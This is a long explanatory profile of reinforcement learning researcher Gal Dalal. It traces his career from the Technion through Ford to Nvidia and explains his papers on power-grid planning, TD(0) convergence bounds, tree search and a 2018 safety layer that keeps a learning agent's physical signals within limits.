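# Gal Dalal: reinforcement learning research from the Technion to Nvidia

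## Who is Gal Dalal, and what path led him from the Technion to Nvidia?

Gal Dalal is an Israeli researcher in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. He works in the chip maker Nvidia's research group in Israel. His best-known paper, from 2018, describes a way to keep a program within physical limits, such as a maximum temperature, while it learns. He wrote it with five researchers at Google DeepMind. In 2019 another of his papers won the best paper award at AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, ranking first among 1,150 accepted papers.

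His theoretical work, according to his NVIDIA Research staff page, *Gal Dalal*, covers decisions that take effect only after a delay, policies that plan several steps ahead, and how fast learning algorithms settle on an answer. His applied work includes self-driving cars, network congestion, memory caches in graphics chips, datacenter cooling and power grids. He published at least 36 papers between 2015 and 2025, according to the bibliographic listing *Gal Dalal*.

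### Reinforcement learning in brief

Dalal has used the example of a controller that cools a datacenter. Every few minutes it reads the temperatures and pressures around the building, which make up the *state*. It then sets the fans and the flow of chilled water, and this setting is the *action*. Afterwards it receives a number, the *reward*, which the engineers might make higher when the cooling uses less electricity. Researchers call the learning program the *agent*, and its rule for picking an action in each state the *policy*. The agent starts with a poor policy, often a random one, and adjusts it to get more reward.

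The next reward alone is a bad guide, though. A controller that switches off the fans saves power at once and pays for it half an hour later, when the room is hot and the chillers have to run flat out. What matters is the *value function*, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to a given policy. Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe (2019), in *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound*, use the standard definition, which in simplified notation reads:

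V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over random outcomes. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now if γ is 0.9, and about 90% if γ is 0.99. A controller with γ at 0.9 gives most weight to the next few readings, while one with γ at 0.99 will give up some savings now to avoid a hot room later.

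Once the agent has estimated the value function for its current policy, it can change the policy to favor actions that lead to better states, then keep repeating both steps. This is called *policy iteration*. A real datacenter has far too many combinations of temperatures and pressures for a table with one value per state, so the agent has to estimate values with a formula or a neural network, which researchers call *function approximation*. These estimates contain errors, and changing the policy based on them can make it worse.

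A more practical difficulty is exploration. An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will never find a better one, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad guess in a datacenter can overheat the servers, whereas in a video game it only loses a round. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent with a random initial policy and no prior knowledge cannot guarantee that it will stay within limits early in training. *Reward shaping*, which adds penalties to the reward to steer the agent away from unwanted states, does not help at this stage because the agent learns that an overheated room is bad only by overheating it. It has to do so often enough for the penalty to affect its value estimates for the earlier decisions that caused the overheating.

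Learning by trial and error without such breaches is called *safe exploration*. Dalal and colleagues use the term *safety signals* for the measured quantities that must stay within limits, such as temperatures and pressures in a datacenter, angles and torques in a robot, or a car's distance to obstacles. In his best-known work, "safety" means keeping these quantities within their limits.

### The Technion, 2013–2018

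Dalal earned his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, summa cum laude, at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He stayed there for his doctorate, with an IBM fellowship. *Shie Mannor*, the web page of Mannor's laboratory, lists the doctorate as running from October 2013 to June 2018.

Shie Mannor, Dalal's supervisor, appears at every later stage of Dalal's career. Mannor has been a professor of electrical engineering at the Technion since 2008 and works on RL and decisions under uncertainty. One of his interests is using data on how the power grid behaves to propose concrete policies for controlling it. Dalal started in this area, and his first listed papers, from 2015 and 2016, deal with grid management and unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power plants should run and when. From 2017, the list also includes mathematical analyses of how fast RL algorithms converge.

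During these years he also interned at IBM Research and Google DeepMind. Neither internship has a published date, but the one at DeepMind almost certainly fell within his doctorate. The first page of the safe exploration paper lists Dalal's affiliations as the Technion and DeepMind, and gives a Technion address for correspondence.

His thesis is listed under two titles. Mannor's page gives "Large Scale Dynamic Optimization for Power Networks", while the Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* gives "Decision Making under Uncertainty: Power System Applications and Finite-Time Analyses". The second is probably the title of the finished thesis, because it covers both the grid work and the convergence proofs he had published by 2018, while the first leaves out the proofs. The two sources give different thesis titles for all four of Mannor's doctoral students who graduated in 2018, most likely because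 Mannor's page still shows earlier working titles.

### Ford, and the puzzle of Amooka-AI

Dalal next worked for Ford. In 2016 Ford had bought SAIPS, a small Israeli company that wrote computer vision software for its self-driving program. On November 7, 2018 Ford announced a new unit inside SAIPS to build the decision-making part of an autonomous car, the software that chooses a maneuver within a fraction of a second in traffic. Mannor was to lead it. The Globes article *Ford to develop car decision-making systems in Israel* named four people from his laboratory who were joining him: Dalal, Assaf Hallak, Eli Meirom (spelled "Marom" in the article) and Elad Gilboa. The first three had just finished doctorates under Mannor, and Gilboa had been a postdoctoral researcher in the group until 2016. Boris Sherman, a machine learning specialist, was to head the team.

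Ford announced a $12.5 million investment in its Israeli computer vision subsidiary, according to *Ford to Boost Israeli Computer Vision Subsidiary with $12.5 Million Investment* (Baumer, 2018). Sources close to the company told Globes the figure was $12 million. Baumer added that Mannor had already joined in August. This was a change of setting for a group that had mostly done theory and simulation. *Ford develops new operation in Israel for car decision-making systems*, in Jewish Business News, included a statement, apparently Mannor's, about applying ideas that had so far mostly solved games to "real world problems that require absolute reliability and safety".

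Mannor's page also lists "Researcher at SAIPS (a Ford company)" as Dalal's first position after the doctorate. But the biography on Dalal's Nvidia page omits SAIPS and describes him as a co-founder of Amooka-AI, "which later became Ford Motor Company's L3 driving policy team".

No available source connects the two accounts. Globes and Baumer mention neither Amooka-AI nor the purchase of any start-up, and Baumer describes Ford's money as going toward a new unit under SAIPS. Both accounts can be true. Mannor's former students may have set up a company, or begun to, and Ford may then have hired the founders into SAIPS instead of announcing an acquisition. That would fit the words "later became" and also Mannor's list, since a list of first jobs could leave out a short-lived venture. But there was little time for this unless the company began before the doctorates ended. Dalal finished in June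 2018, and The Org's *Assaf Hallak*, a directory entry for his colleague, lists Hallak at SAIPS from that month. It is not known what Amooka-AI made, who else founded it, or whether Ford paid for it.

The label "L3" is also a little odd. It refers to Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for automated driving. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must pay attention the whole time; S&P Global puts Tesla's cars in this class. Level 3 is "hands-free, eyes-off" driving, a phrase from *Greydon Foil*, an IEEE conference page about an engineer at a Ford subsidiary. The driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human backup within the area or conditions it was built for.

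According to newspaper reports, Ford's 2018 announcement was about autonomous cars in general and specified no level of automation. As late as May 2021, the news site NoCamels ran a story headlined *Israeli Startup SAIPS Is Helping Ford Roll Out Self-Driving Vehicles By 2022* (2021), which does not suggest a driver-assistance product. Ford set up Latitude AI, a subsidiary specifically for Level 3, in early 2023, when Dalal had already been publishing with Nvidia colleagues for years. Many of Latitude's experts came from Argo AI, a different self-driving company. The Israeli team may have changed its target at some point, or the biography may apply a later label to earlier work.

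### Nvidia

Dalal's biography has no starting date for Nvidia either, though the evidence points to 2020. The earliest paper on his Nvidia page dates from December 2020, and Mannor's list, on NVIDIA Research's *Shie Mannor*, begins with the same paper. Hallak left SAIPS in April 2020 and started at Nvidia in June, according to The Org. If the group moved more or less together, Dalal arrived around the middle of the year. The 2019 paper with Szörényi and Thoppe lists his affiliation as the Technion, but this is weak evidence of when he joined Nvidia. He had finished his doctorate more than a year earlier and gone to Ford, so he evidently kept using the university's name on academic work after he left.

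His most recent confirmed position is Senior Research Scientist. The staff page that lists this title is undated, but its newest entry is a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

The Tel Aviv laboratory studies the theory and applications of deep learning, with a focus on computer vision and RL, according to NVIDIA Research's *NVIDIA Tel-Aviv Lab*. Its leader, Gal Chechik, is also a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University and joined Nvidia from Google in 2018 to run its research in Israel, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Gal Chechik*. His papers are mostly about images and language. Mannor and his former students brought much of the RL research to the laboratory.

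### The same few people

Five people from Mannor's laboratory, including Mannor himself, went to Ford. Mannor, Dalal, Hallak and Meirom later worked with Nvidia, while Gilboa has no visible Nvidia connection. Chen Tessler, another of Mannor's doctoral students, also joined the Tel Aviv laboratory and worked with Dalal on network congestion.

The overlap shows in the eight papers on Dalal's Nvidia page. Mannor is a co-author of all eight, Chechik of six and Hallak of four. Two of the papers have first authors, Esther Derman and Guy Tennenholtz, who were Mannor's doctoral students at the Technion. Meirom has shared employers with Dalal from the Technion onward, but NVIDIA Research's *Eli Meirom* lists no paper they wrote together.

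Some collaborators who never worked with Dalal at Ford or Nvidia also come from the same laboratory. Yonathan Efroni wrote his doctorate there on lookahead, which means choosing an action after working out the consequences of several steps. He was the first author of the paper that won the AAAI award, which Dalal and his co-authors cite in *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023). Balázs Szörényi was a postdoctoral researcher with Mannor from June 2015 to December 2017 and then moved to Yahoo Research in New York. Gugan Thoppe, who was at Duke University in 2019, is the main long-term co-author who does not appear among the laboratory's members. He worked with Dalal on the convergence proofs and the 2025 ICML paper.

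Dalal has little public presence outside his papers. Mannor presented the Tel Aviv group's work on tree search at Nvidia's GTC conference in November 2021, although Dalal was first author on the corresponding paper. There is no known talk, interview or post in which Dalal discusses AI risk, alignment or governance.

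## What did his doctoral research find about power grids and learning algorithms?

In his doctorate, Dalal's power grid work and convergence proofs both involve TD(0), a standard algorithm for estimating a value function. He used it on a simulated grid in 2016, and a year later he and his co-authors published bounds on how quickly it learns.

### Planning a grid months, a day and minutes ahead

The operator of a high-voltage grid chooses maintenance dates months ahead, decides a day ahead which power plants will run, and adjusts their output through the day. Each decision limits the later ones. If a line is down for repairs in March, the daily plans for March have fewer options, and a plant left out of tomorrow's plan can't make up for a drop in wind that afternoon. The operator must also make the early decisions before knowing demand, wind output or which equipment will fail.

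To judge an early decision properly, a planner would have to simulate all the later ones under many possible futures, which takes far too long on a large grid. Dalal instead used a *proxy*, a fast approximation of the later decisions.

*Hierarchical Decision Making In Electricity Grid Management* (Dalal, Gilboa and Mannor, 2016) applied the idea to the two faster levels. The slow layer runs once a day. Its state is the forecast of demand and wind for the next 24 hours, and its action is the set of generators to switch on. The fast layer runs every hour. Its state is the actual demand, wind, generation and condition of the lines, and its action is a change in the output of the running generators.

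The reward comes from the industry's N-1 rule, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The authors scored reliability as the share of single-line failures after which the power-flow equations still have a solution. This score exists only in the fast layer, because nobody can tell how reliable a daily plan is until the day unfolds. They therefore used the fast layer's value function as the proxy for judging each day-ahead policy.

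The algorithm alternates between estimating that value and improving the day-ahead policy. In each round it draws 200 candidate policies from a probability distribution, simulates 50 three-day episodes with each, and uses TD(0) to estimate each candidate's real-time value function. It scores the candidates by averaging each estimate over the same set of grid states, so that no candidate benefits from easy simulated days. The best fifth of the candidates determine the distribution for the next round. The real-time rule stays fixed and shifts generation to match demand minus wind.

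The test grid was IEEE RTS-96, a standard network comparable to the grid of a medium-sized country. It has 73 nodes, 99 generators and 120 transmission lines, to which the researchers added nine wind generators. Because 99 generators can be switched on and off in 2⁹⁹ ways, they drew 20 sets of generators at random beforehand and let the policy choose among those. The scores of the best candidates leveled off after eight rounds.

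Dalal and colleagues then compared the learned policy with three simple rules over 2,000 simulated episodes each. All three rules considered only sets of generators that could meet the day's highest forecast demand. One chose a set at random, one chose the cheapest, and one chose the most flexible, meaning the set with the largest ratio between maximum and minimum output. The learned policy was more reliable than all three, although the paper shows this only in box plots and gives no figure for the margin. The flexible rule is a fairer comparison than the cheapest one, because the reward didn't include cost.

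According to the learned value function, reliability fell roughly with the square of the gap between actual and forecast demand, and rose when generation was spread more evenly across the network. Spreading generation out costs more because the operator can't rely on the cheapest plants alone.

### Looking up an answer instead of computing it

To compare maintenance schedules for a whole year, a planner has to solve the unit commitment problem (which plants run and when) for thousands of simulated days. *Unit Commitment using Nearest Neighbor as a Short-Term Proxy* (2016) replaced most of those calculations with a lookup. Dalal, Gilboa and colleagues solved 14,000 varied days exactly and stored the solutions. For a new day, the program finds the stored day with the most similar demand, wind and line outages, and reuses its solution.

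On RTS-96, an exact solution took 81 seconds on average and a lookup took 0.31 seconds, about 260 times faster. Across 1,000 test days, the cost of the looked-up solution differed from the true optimum by 3.6% on average, and the correlation between the two costs was 0.96. When the daily plan also had to satisfy the N-1 rule, the exact solver became about ten times slower but the lookup did not, which made the lookup roughly a thousand times faster. Building the store took about two days on a 100-core cluster, so the method saves time only for someone who needs many more than 14,000 solutions, such as a planner comparing schedules.

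The method's weak point is the number of stored days it needs. Each additional line that might be out of service doubles the number of possible networks. The RTS-96 test had 24 candidate outages, giving about 16.8 million combinations. Dalal and his coauthors cut this to 3,072 by assigning each of the grid's three zones its own part of the year for maintenance, a restriction that a real operator might not accept.

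Dalal, Gilboa and colleagues (2018), in *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy*, used the lookup for its intended task, scheduling outages. They had to fit 30 line outages, each a month long, into one year on RTS-96 at the lowest expected operating cost. With 95% probability, average reliability had to be at least 0.8 and average cuts in supply no more than 0.5% of load capacity. They used the search method from the 2016 grid paper, with 75 candidate schedules per round. On a smaller network, they also checked four arbitrary schedules with both the lookup and the exact solver, which gave similar costs and reliability throughout the year.

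The final RTS-96 schedule reached a reliability of about 83% and cut about 0.05% of the load. It had lower costs and cut less load than any of 100 random schedules. One random schedule was more reliable, at over 90%, but cut far more load. Random schedules are easy to beat, though, and the paper doesn't compare the final schedule with one drawn up by experienced planners.

### Who paid for the grid work, and did anyone use it?

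The European Union funded at least part of this research through GARPUR, a four-year project that began in September 2013 to find a successor to the N-1 rule. *Pathways for mid-term and long-term asset management* (Wehenkel, Karangelos and colleagues, 2016), a GARPUR report, lists Dalal, Gilboa and Mannor among its authors and names the EU grant. Louis Wehenkel of the University of Liège, the project's scientific adviser, also co-wrote the lookup and outage papers. The 2016 paper on day-ahead planning has no funding note, but it has the same Technion authors and the same subject, so GARPUR probably supported it too.

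The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes machine-learning proxies and a search for outage schedules that closely match Dalal's papers. It classes this software as "research-grade". Four grid operators tested GARPUR's general methodology, and the summary calls the results very promising. Wehenkel and colleagues were more cautious about the maintenance tools, which they thought needed to present results more clearly before being tested in near real-life conditions. No operator is known to have run a grid with one of Dalal's algorithms.

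### How fast does TD(0) learn?

The 2016 grid algorithm ranked 200 policies using estimates from only 50 short simulations per policy. The ranking's accuracy depended on those estimates, and at the time there was little theory on how accurate such estimates would be after a limited number of steps.

TD(0) with linear function approximation describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), its *features*, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·θ. After each step from a state sₙ to a next state s′ₙ with reward rₙ, it corrects the weights θ:

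θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + αₙ [rₙ + γ φ(s′ₙ)·θₙ − φ(sₙ)·θₙ] φ(sₙ)

The term in brackets is the difference between a new and an old estimate of a state's value. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 12 and γ is 0.9, then the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 and the difference is 1.8. In the simplest case, where every state has its own weight, a step size αₙ of 0.1 moves the old estimate from 10 to 10.18.

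Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had proved in 1997 that this process converges eventually. From that alone an engineer can't tell whether the estimate will be usable after a thousand steps or a trillion. A *finite-time bound* limits the error after a given number of steps n. Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Finite Sample Analyses for TD(0) with Function Approximation*, proved two such bounds. The first is for step sizes αₙ = 1/(n+1)^σ, with σ between 0 and 1:

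E‖θₙ − θ*‖² ≤ K₁ e^(−(λ/2) n^(1−σ)) + K₂/n^σ

The left side is the average squared distance from θ*, the weights TD(0) finally settles on. K₁ and K₂ are constants, and λ is a positive number that is larger when the average correction pulls the weights more strongly toward θ*. The first term on the right comes from the poor starting guess and the second from random noise. Step sizes that shrink quickly reduce the noise more but the starting error less. With λ at 0.1 and σ at 0.9, a million steps remove only about 18% of the first term, while the noise term falls to K₂/251,000. With σ at 0.5, the first term is almost zero, but the noise term falls only to K₂/1,000.

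The second bound holds with high probability instead of on average, for step sizes of 1/(n+1). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−min{1/2, λ/(λ+1)}), where λ is a closely related measure of the pull. This rate is very slow when the pull is weak. If λ is 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, and halving the guaranteed error takes about 2,000 times as many steps. Dalal and colleagues note that the rate reaches 1/√n once λ is 1 or more, but the theorem also assumes features of length at most 1/2, which keeps λ below 1/2 and the exponent below 1/3.

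Both results assume that every sample is drawn independently, but a real agent sees one state after another, and neighboring states resemble each other. Dalal and his co-authors acknowledge this and note that many systems store past steps and shuffle them, which brings the data closer to independence. They presented their bounds as the first for TD(0) in its original form, while *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) credits Korda and La with the first finite-time analysis, in 2015. The disagreement is mostly about whether the 2015 work counts as an analysis of the original algorithm. Dalal and his co-authors knew of it but argued that it covered only altered versions of the algorithm or averages of its estimates.

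The same group also studied algorithms that, unlike TD(0), suit *off-policy* learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. These algorithms update two linked sets of weights, a slow one with step size n^(−α) and a fast one with step size n^(−β), where α is larger than β. Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-time bound for such methods, with an error of about n^(−min{α−β, β/2}). In the 2019 paper, Dalal, Thoppe and Szörényi improved this to n^(−α/2) for the slow weights and n^(−β/2) for the fast ones, and showed that no better general rate is possible. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.6, halving the guaranteed error of the slow weights takes about 4.7 times as many steps instead of 10. Both proofs require the program to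 pull the weights back into a fixed region at rare intervals. The 2019 result also raises the question of why to use two step sizes, since by these rates a single one of about 1/n would do at least as well. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) cites both papers and studies the more realistic case of samples that depend on one another.

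### Looking several steps ahead

These bounds concern the first half of policy iteration, which estimates the value of a policy. Dalal then worked with Yonathan Efroni on the second half, which improves the policy. The textbook method picks the action that looks best one step ahead. Game programs such as AlphaGo had done much better by searching many moves ahead, but no theory of policy iteration covered that approach.

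*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) describes an *h-greedy* policy, which finds the best plan for the next h steps, using the value estimate for whatever comes afterwards, and takes the plan's first action. If the program then computes the exact value of the new policy, the distance from the optimal value is multiplied by at most γ^h each round, compared with γ for one-step lookahead. A larger h means fewer rounds, but each round takes more computation.

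They also defined a version with a setting, κ (kappa), that varies continuously from 0, which is one-step lookahead, to 1, which is solving the whole problem. In between, the program solves an easier problem, with the discount factor reduced from γ to κγ and an adjusted reward, so the method can be built on existing algorithms. Tomar, Efroni and Ghavamzadeh (2019), in *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built it on DQN and TRPO, two widely used deep RL algorithms, and outperformed both on Atari games and simulated robots when κ was in the right range.

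Lookahead also brought an unexpected problem for the many algorithms that, for stability, move only part of the way from the old policy to the new one. With one-step lookahead and no estimation errors, such a partial move never makes the policy worse. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that with deeper lookahead, a partial move can make the policy worse unless the move is large enough.

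### The award-winning paper on tree search

Computing the exact value of every new policy usually takes too much computation. In practice, a program follows the policy for m steps, adds up the rewards, and uses its old value estimate for the rest. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this shortcut works badly with lookahead. The paper won the AAAI best paper award in 2019.

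A tree search of depth h starts at the current state, the *root*, and applies the old value estimates only at the *leaves*, the states h steps away. It then works back from the leaves to compute better estimates for the states in between. Programs commonly used these better estimates to choose an action, then discarded them and went back to the old ones to evaluate the new policy.

Dalal and his co-authors proved that the error after such a round can be as large as (γ^m + γ^h) times the error before it. For γ = 0.9, h = 3 and m = 1, the factor is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, so the estimate can get worse. With the same γ and h, the factor drops below 1 only when m is at least 13.

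They also built a four-state example that reaches this limit. With the numbers above, the agent starts in a state whose true optimal value is 10 but whose estimate is 0. It can move "up", to a state that pays 1 at every step forever, or "right", for a single payment of 2.71. The state on the right has a true value of 0 but an old estimate of −10. The search corrects this estimate to 0 because the agent could move from there to a harmless state. Over three steps the two moves now look equally good, so the agent may go right. But the evaluation then uses the old −10, which gives the starting state a value of 2.71 − 0.9 × 10 = −6.29 and increases the largest error from 10 to 16.29.

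The remedy is to keep the values that the search has already computed for the root's children, the states one step away, and use them in place of the old estimates during evaluation. In the example, the starting state then gets 2.71 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.71, and its error falls to 7.29. In general, the corrected method multiplies the error by γ^h each round, whatever the value of m. With a discount of 0.9 and a depth of 3, that factor is 0.9³ = 0.729, so reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes 15 rounds, compared with 44 for one-step lookahead. Fewer rounds do not necessarily mean less computing time, because the work of a full tree search grows exponentially with depth.

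A deeper search also limits the damage from inaccurate values. If each evaluation is off by at most ε and the search itself is exact, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2γ^h ε / ((1−γ)(1−γ^h)), where γ is the discount factor and h is the lookahead depth. At a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 180ε for one-step lookahead and about 54ε for depth 3.

Efroni and colleagues tested both methods on a small grid world, where an agent moves between squares and one randomly chosen square gives a reward of 1. The usual method needed up to ten times as many simulator calls as the corrected one, though the gap narrowed as m grew. The usual method still reached the right answer when there was no noise. The proof removes the guarantee that the usual method converges, but Efroni and colleagues say they did not prove that it ever fails to.

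Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver had already tried this remedy in 1999 for practical reasons and found that it worked better, and the chess program Giraffe later used it. The paper added an explanation of why it helps and by how much. Dalal and his coauthors also suggested that it could improve AlphaGo Zero, which did not feed the search's optimal values back in this way, but they tested nothing larger than the grid world. At Nvidia, Dalal applied tree search to larger problems.

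## How does the 2018 safety layer keep a learning agent within limits, and where does it fail?

In January 2018, a few months before the end of his doctorate, Dalal published his safe exploration paper with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Matej Vecerik, Todd Hester, Cosmin Paduraru and Yuval Tassa of Google DeepMind, where he had been an intern. They wanted an agent to learn on a physical system without ever breaking a limit, even during its first random actions. Safety here only means keeping the safety signals within their limits, so a cooling controller that wasted electricity would still count as safe as long as nothing overheated.

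The goal is easier to reach when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, because engineers can train a classifier beforehand to rule out the unsafe ones. That doesn't work for a fan speed or a steering angle, which can take infinitely many values. Dalal and colleagues therefore concentrated on systems in which a different action can avert a breach within one or a few steps. Temperatures in a cooling system, for instance, change gradually, so there is usually time to react. They conceded that the goal might be out of reach in general, because in some problems an action can cause harm many steps later.

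The safety layer is a final calculation that changes the agent's chosen action only as much as needed to keep the predicted safety signals within their limits.

### Predicting and correcting an action

The layer first needs a prediction of each safety signal after the next action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the current reading, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The term g(s) lists how much the signal rises per unit of each part of the action. A small neural network computes g(s) from the state, so the predicted effect of a fan can differ between a hot room and a cool one. In any given state, though, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

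Dalal and colleagues trained one such network per signal before the RL began. They let the agent take random actions, recorded each state, action and next state, and adjusted the network to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Ten hidden neurons were enough. The random actions were meant to show that the method doesn't depend on who or what produced the data. Earlier methods for learning safely from logs required a formula for the policy that produced them. Nobody can write one down for a real datacenter, where people and complicated software made the past decisions. Variety in the data mattered more than accurate predictions. When they kept one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the predictions improved but the safety layer worked less well.

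With μ(s) for the action that the policy proposes and Cᵢ for the limit on signal i, the layer solves this problem at every step:

minimize ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every i

*OptLayer* (2017), by Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, had already described a correction of this kind for a robot arm. But its authors designed the arm's constraints by hand and used an iterative solver, which they set to ten rounds per action. Dalal and colleagues learned the constraints from data and avoided the solver by assuming that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that the corrected action just meets it and it shapes the correction. The solution is then a formula that takes three lines of code:

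λᵢ = max(0, [gᵢ(s)·μ(s) + cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ] / [gᵢ(s)·gᵢ(s)])

a* = μ(s) − λg(s), using the signal with the largest λ

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If no signal would exceed its limit, every λ is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

Suppose a server room is at 26 °C and the limit is 27 °C. The two parts of the action are reductions in fan speed and water flow, with g = (2, 1). The policy outputs (1, 0.5), so the predicted temperature is 26 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 28.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C above the limit. The multiplier λ is 1.5 / (2² + 1²) = 0.3, so the corrected action is (1 − 0.3 × 2, 0.5 − 0.3 × 1) = (0.4, 0.2). The new predicted temperature is 26 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 27 °C.

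### Two limits at once

The formula can fail when two limits constrain the action at the same time. Suppose two signals are both at 0 and each has a limit of 0.5, with g = (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, and the proposed action is (1, 1). Both multipliers are 0.5, but the layer corrects for only one limit. If it corrects for the first, the result is (0.5, 1), which exceeds the second limit by 0.5, whereas the correct result is (0.5, 0.5).

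Dalal and colleagues argued that an agent avoiding obstacles usually has a single nearest obstacle. They saw no trouble near corners in their experiments, probably because the layer had time to correct for the second wall at the next step. For other systems, they suggested either trying every combination of constraints that might be active, which is practical if there are few constraints, or merging signals, such as by training one network to predict the smaller of two distances. They tried merging only on their simplest task, with two constraints, and got similar results.

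### Ball and Spaceship

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball moves along a line in Ball-1D and inside a cube in Ball-3D. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, the agent fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a fixed target. The corridor has two parallel walls, and the arena has four walls that form a diamond. The spaceship is harder to control than the ball because it keeps drifting after the thrusters stop. Crossing a boundary ends the episode in all four tasks, and the agent earns a reward in the spaceship tasks only when it reaches the target.

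For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the prediction networks. These episodes could end in a violation, so "zero violations" applies only to what came afterwards. Dalal and colleagues suggested that engineers in a real plant could set the limit below the dangerous value and have a cautious backup controller take over whenever the agent reached that limit.

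They then trained agents with DDPG, a standard deep RL algorithm for continuous actions. They compared DDPG alone, with reward shaping, and with the safety layer, using 10 random seeds for each. The reward shaping subtracted a penalty whenever the agent came too close to a wall. They tested six widths for this penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and used the best width for each task in the comparison.

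The agent with the safety layer had no violations on any task or seed. With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at all six widths, and the best width differed from task to task. Shaping improved on plain DDPG in the Ball tasks, but the agent with the layer earned the most reward and learned faster. On Spaceship, only the agent with the layer converged, and reward shaping made the returns highly negative.

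The safety layer sped up learning partly because of how the tasks were designed. A crash sent the spaceship back to its starting area, so an agent without the layer seldom found the target. With the layer, the agent could keep flying around an enclosed space until it found the target.

The violation counts also need careful interpretation. Dalal and colleagues set the layer to start correcting before the real boundary, 0.1 from each wall in the Ball tasks and 0.05 in Spaceship, where the corridor was 1 wide, but they counted a violation only when the agent crossed the real boundary. The counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. This is slightly weaker evidence than counting violations during training, when DDPG normally adds random noise to its actions.

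### Why a one-step correction can come too late

Even if the layer predicts the next step perfectly, it may act too late. Imagine a cart 30 cm from a limit, moving 20 cm per step, with brakes that can reduce its speed by 5 cm per step. If it brakes now, it rolls another 15, 10 and 5 cm and stops exactly at the limit. But without braking it would still be 10 cm short of the limit after the next step, so the layer doesn't change the action. If the cart starts braking one step later, it ends up 20 cm past the limit even with full braking. A safety margin of 20 cm would have prevented this, but someone has to choose the margin, and the right one depends on the speed and the brakes.

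The 2018 model also has no term for changes that the action doesn't cause. If the action is zero, the predicted signal equals the current one, even when a room is warming up or a spaceship is drifting toward a wall. The layer still kept the spaceship off the walls, probably because of the margin and the damping in the simulation.

The correction also does not account for the equipment's limits. If the room is already at 27.5 °C, g is (0.2, 0.1) and the proposed action is (0, 0), the formula gives (−2, −1). If the fan and pump can only go to −1, the real temperature will be higher than predicted.

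Dalal and colleagues proved that their formula solves the simplified problem when at most one constraint is active, but not that the real signal stays within its limit. In the server room example, the layer aims for exactly 27 °C, so any underestimate of the temperature leads to a violation unless the margin is large enough to cover it.

### How the layer did in other researchers' tests

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added the layer to TD3, a successor to DDPG, and ran it on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each. They measured the percentage of steps that broke a limit over all of training and in tests afterwards.

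| Task and limit | Training, TD3 alone | Training, with layer | Afterwards, TD3 alone | Afterwards, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 62.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Pole on a cart, rotation speed | 20.0% | 18.3% | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Quadrotor, permitted area | 42.2% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Point robot, hazard zones | 12.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm, collisions | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
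| Car, collisions and leaving the road | 6.2% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The layer usually reduced violations, but they remained far above zero on most tasks, and on three tasks it made little difference during training. Zhang and colleagues blamed errors in the linear model and a correction that accounts for only the next step. Their method, which predicts long-term cost and adjusts the action in up to 20 small steps, reduced the quadrotor's violations after training to 0.17%. It took about three times as long as the safety layer to compute an action.

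The test put the 2018 method at a disadvantage, however. Zhang and colleagues gave every algorithm a yes-or-no signal, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Dalal's layer was built for smooth quantities such as distances, which change as the robot approaches a limit. A yes-or-no signal stays at 0 until the robot has already exceeded the limit. The results therefore show how the layer performs without a suitable measurement, and are weaker evidence of how it would perform with one.

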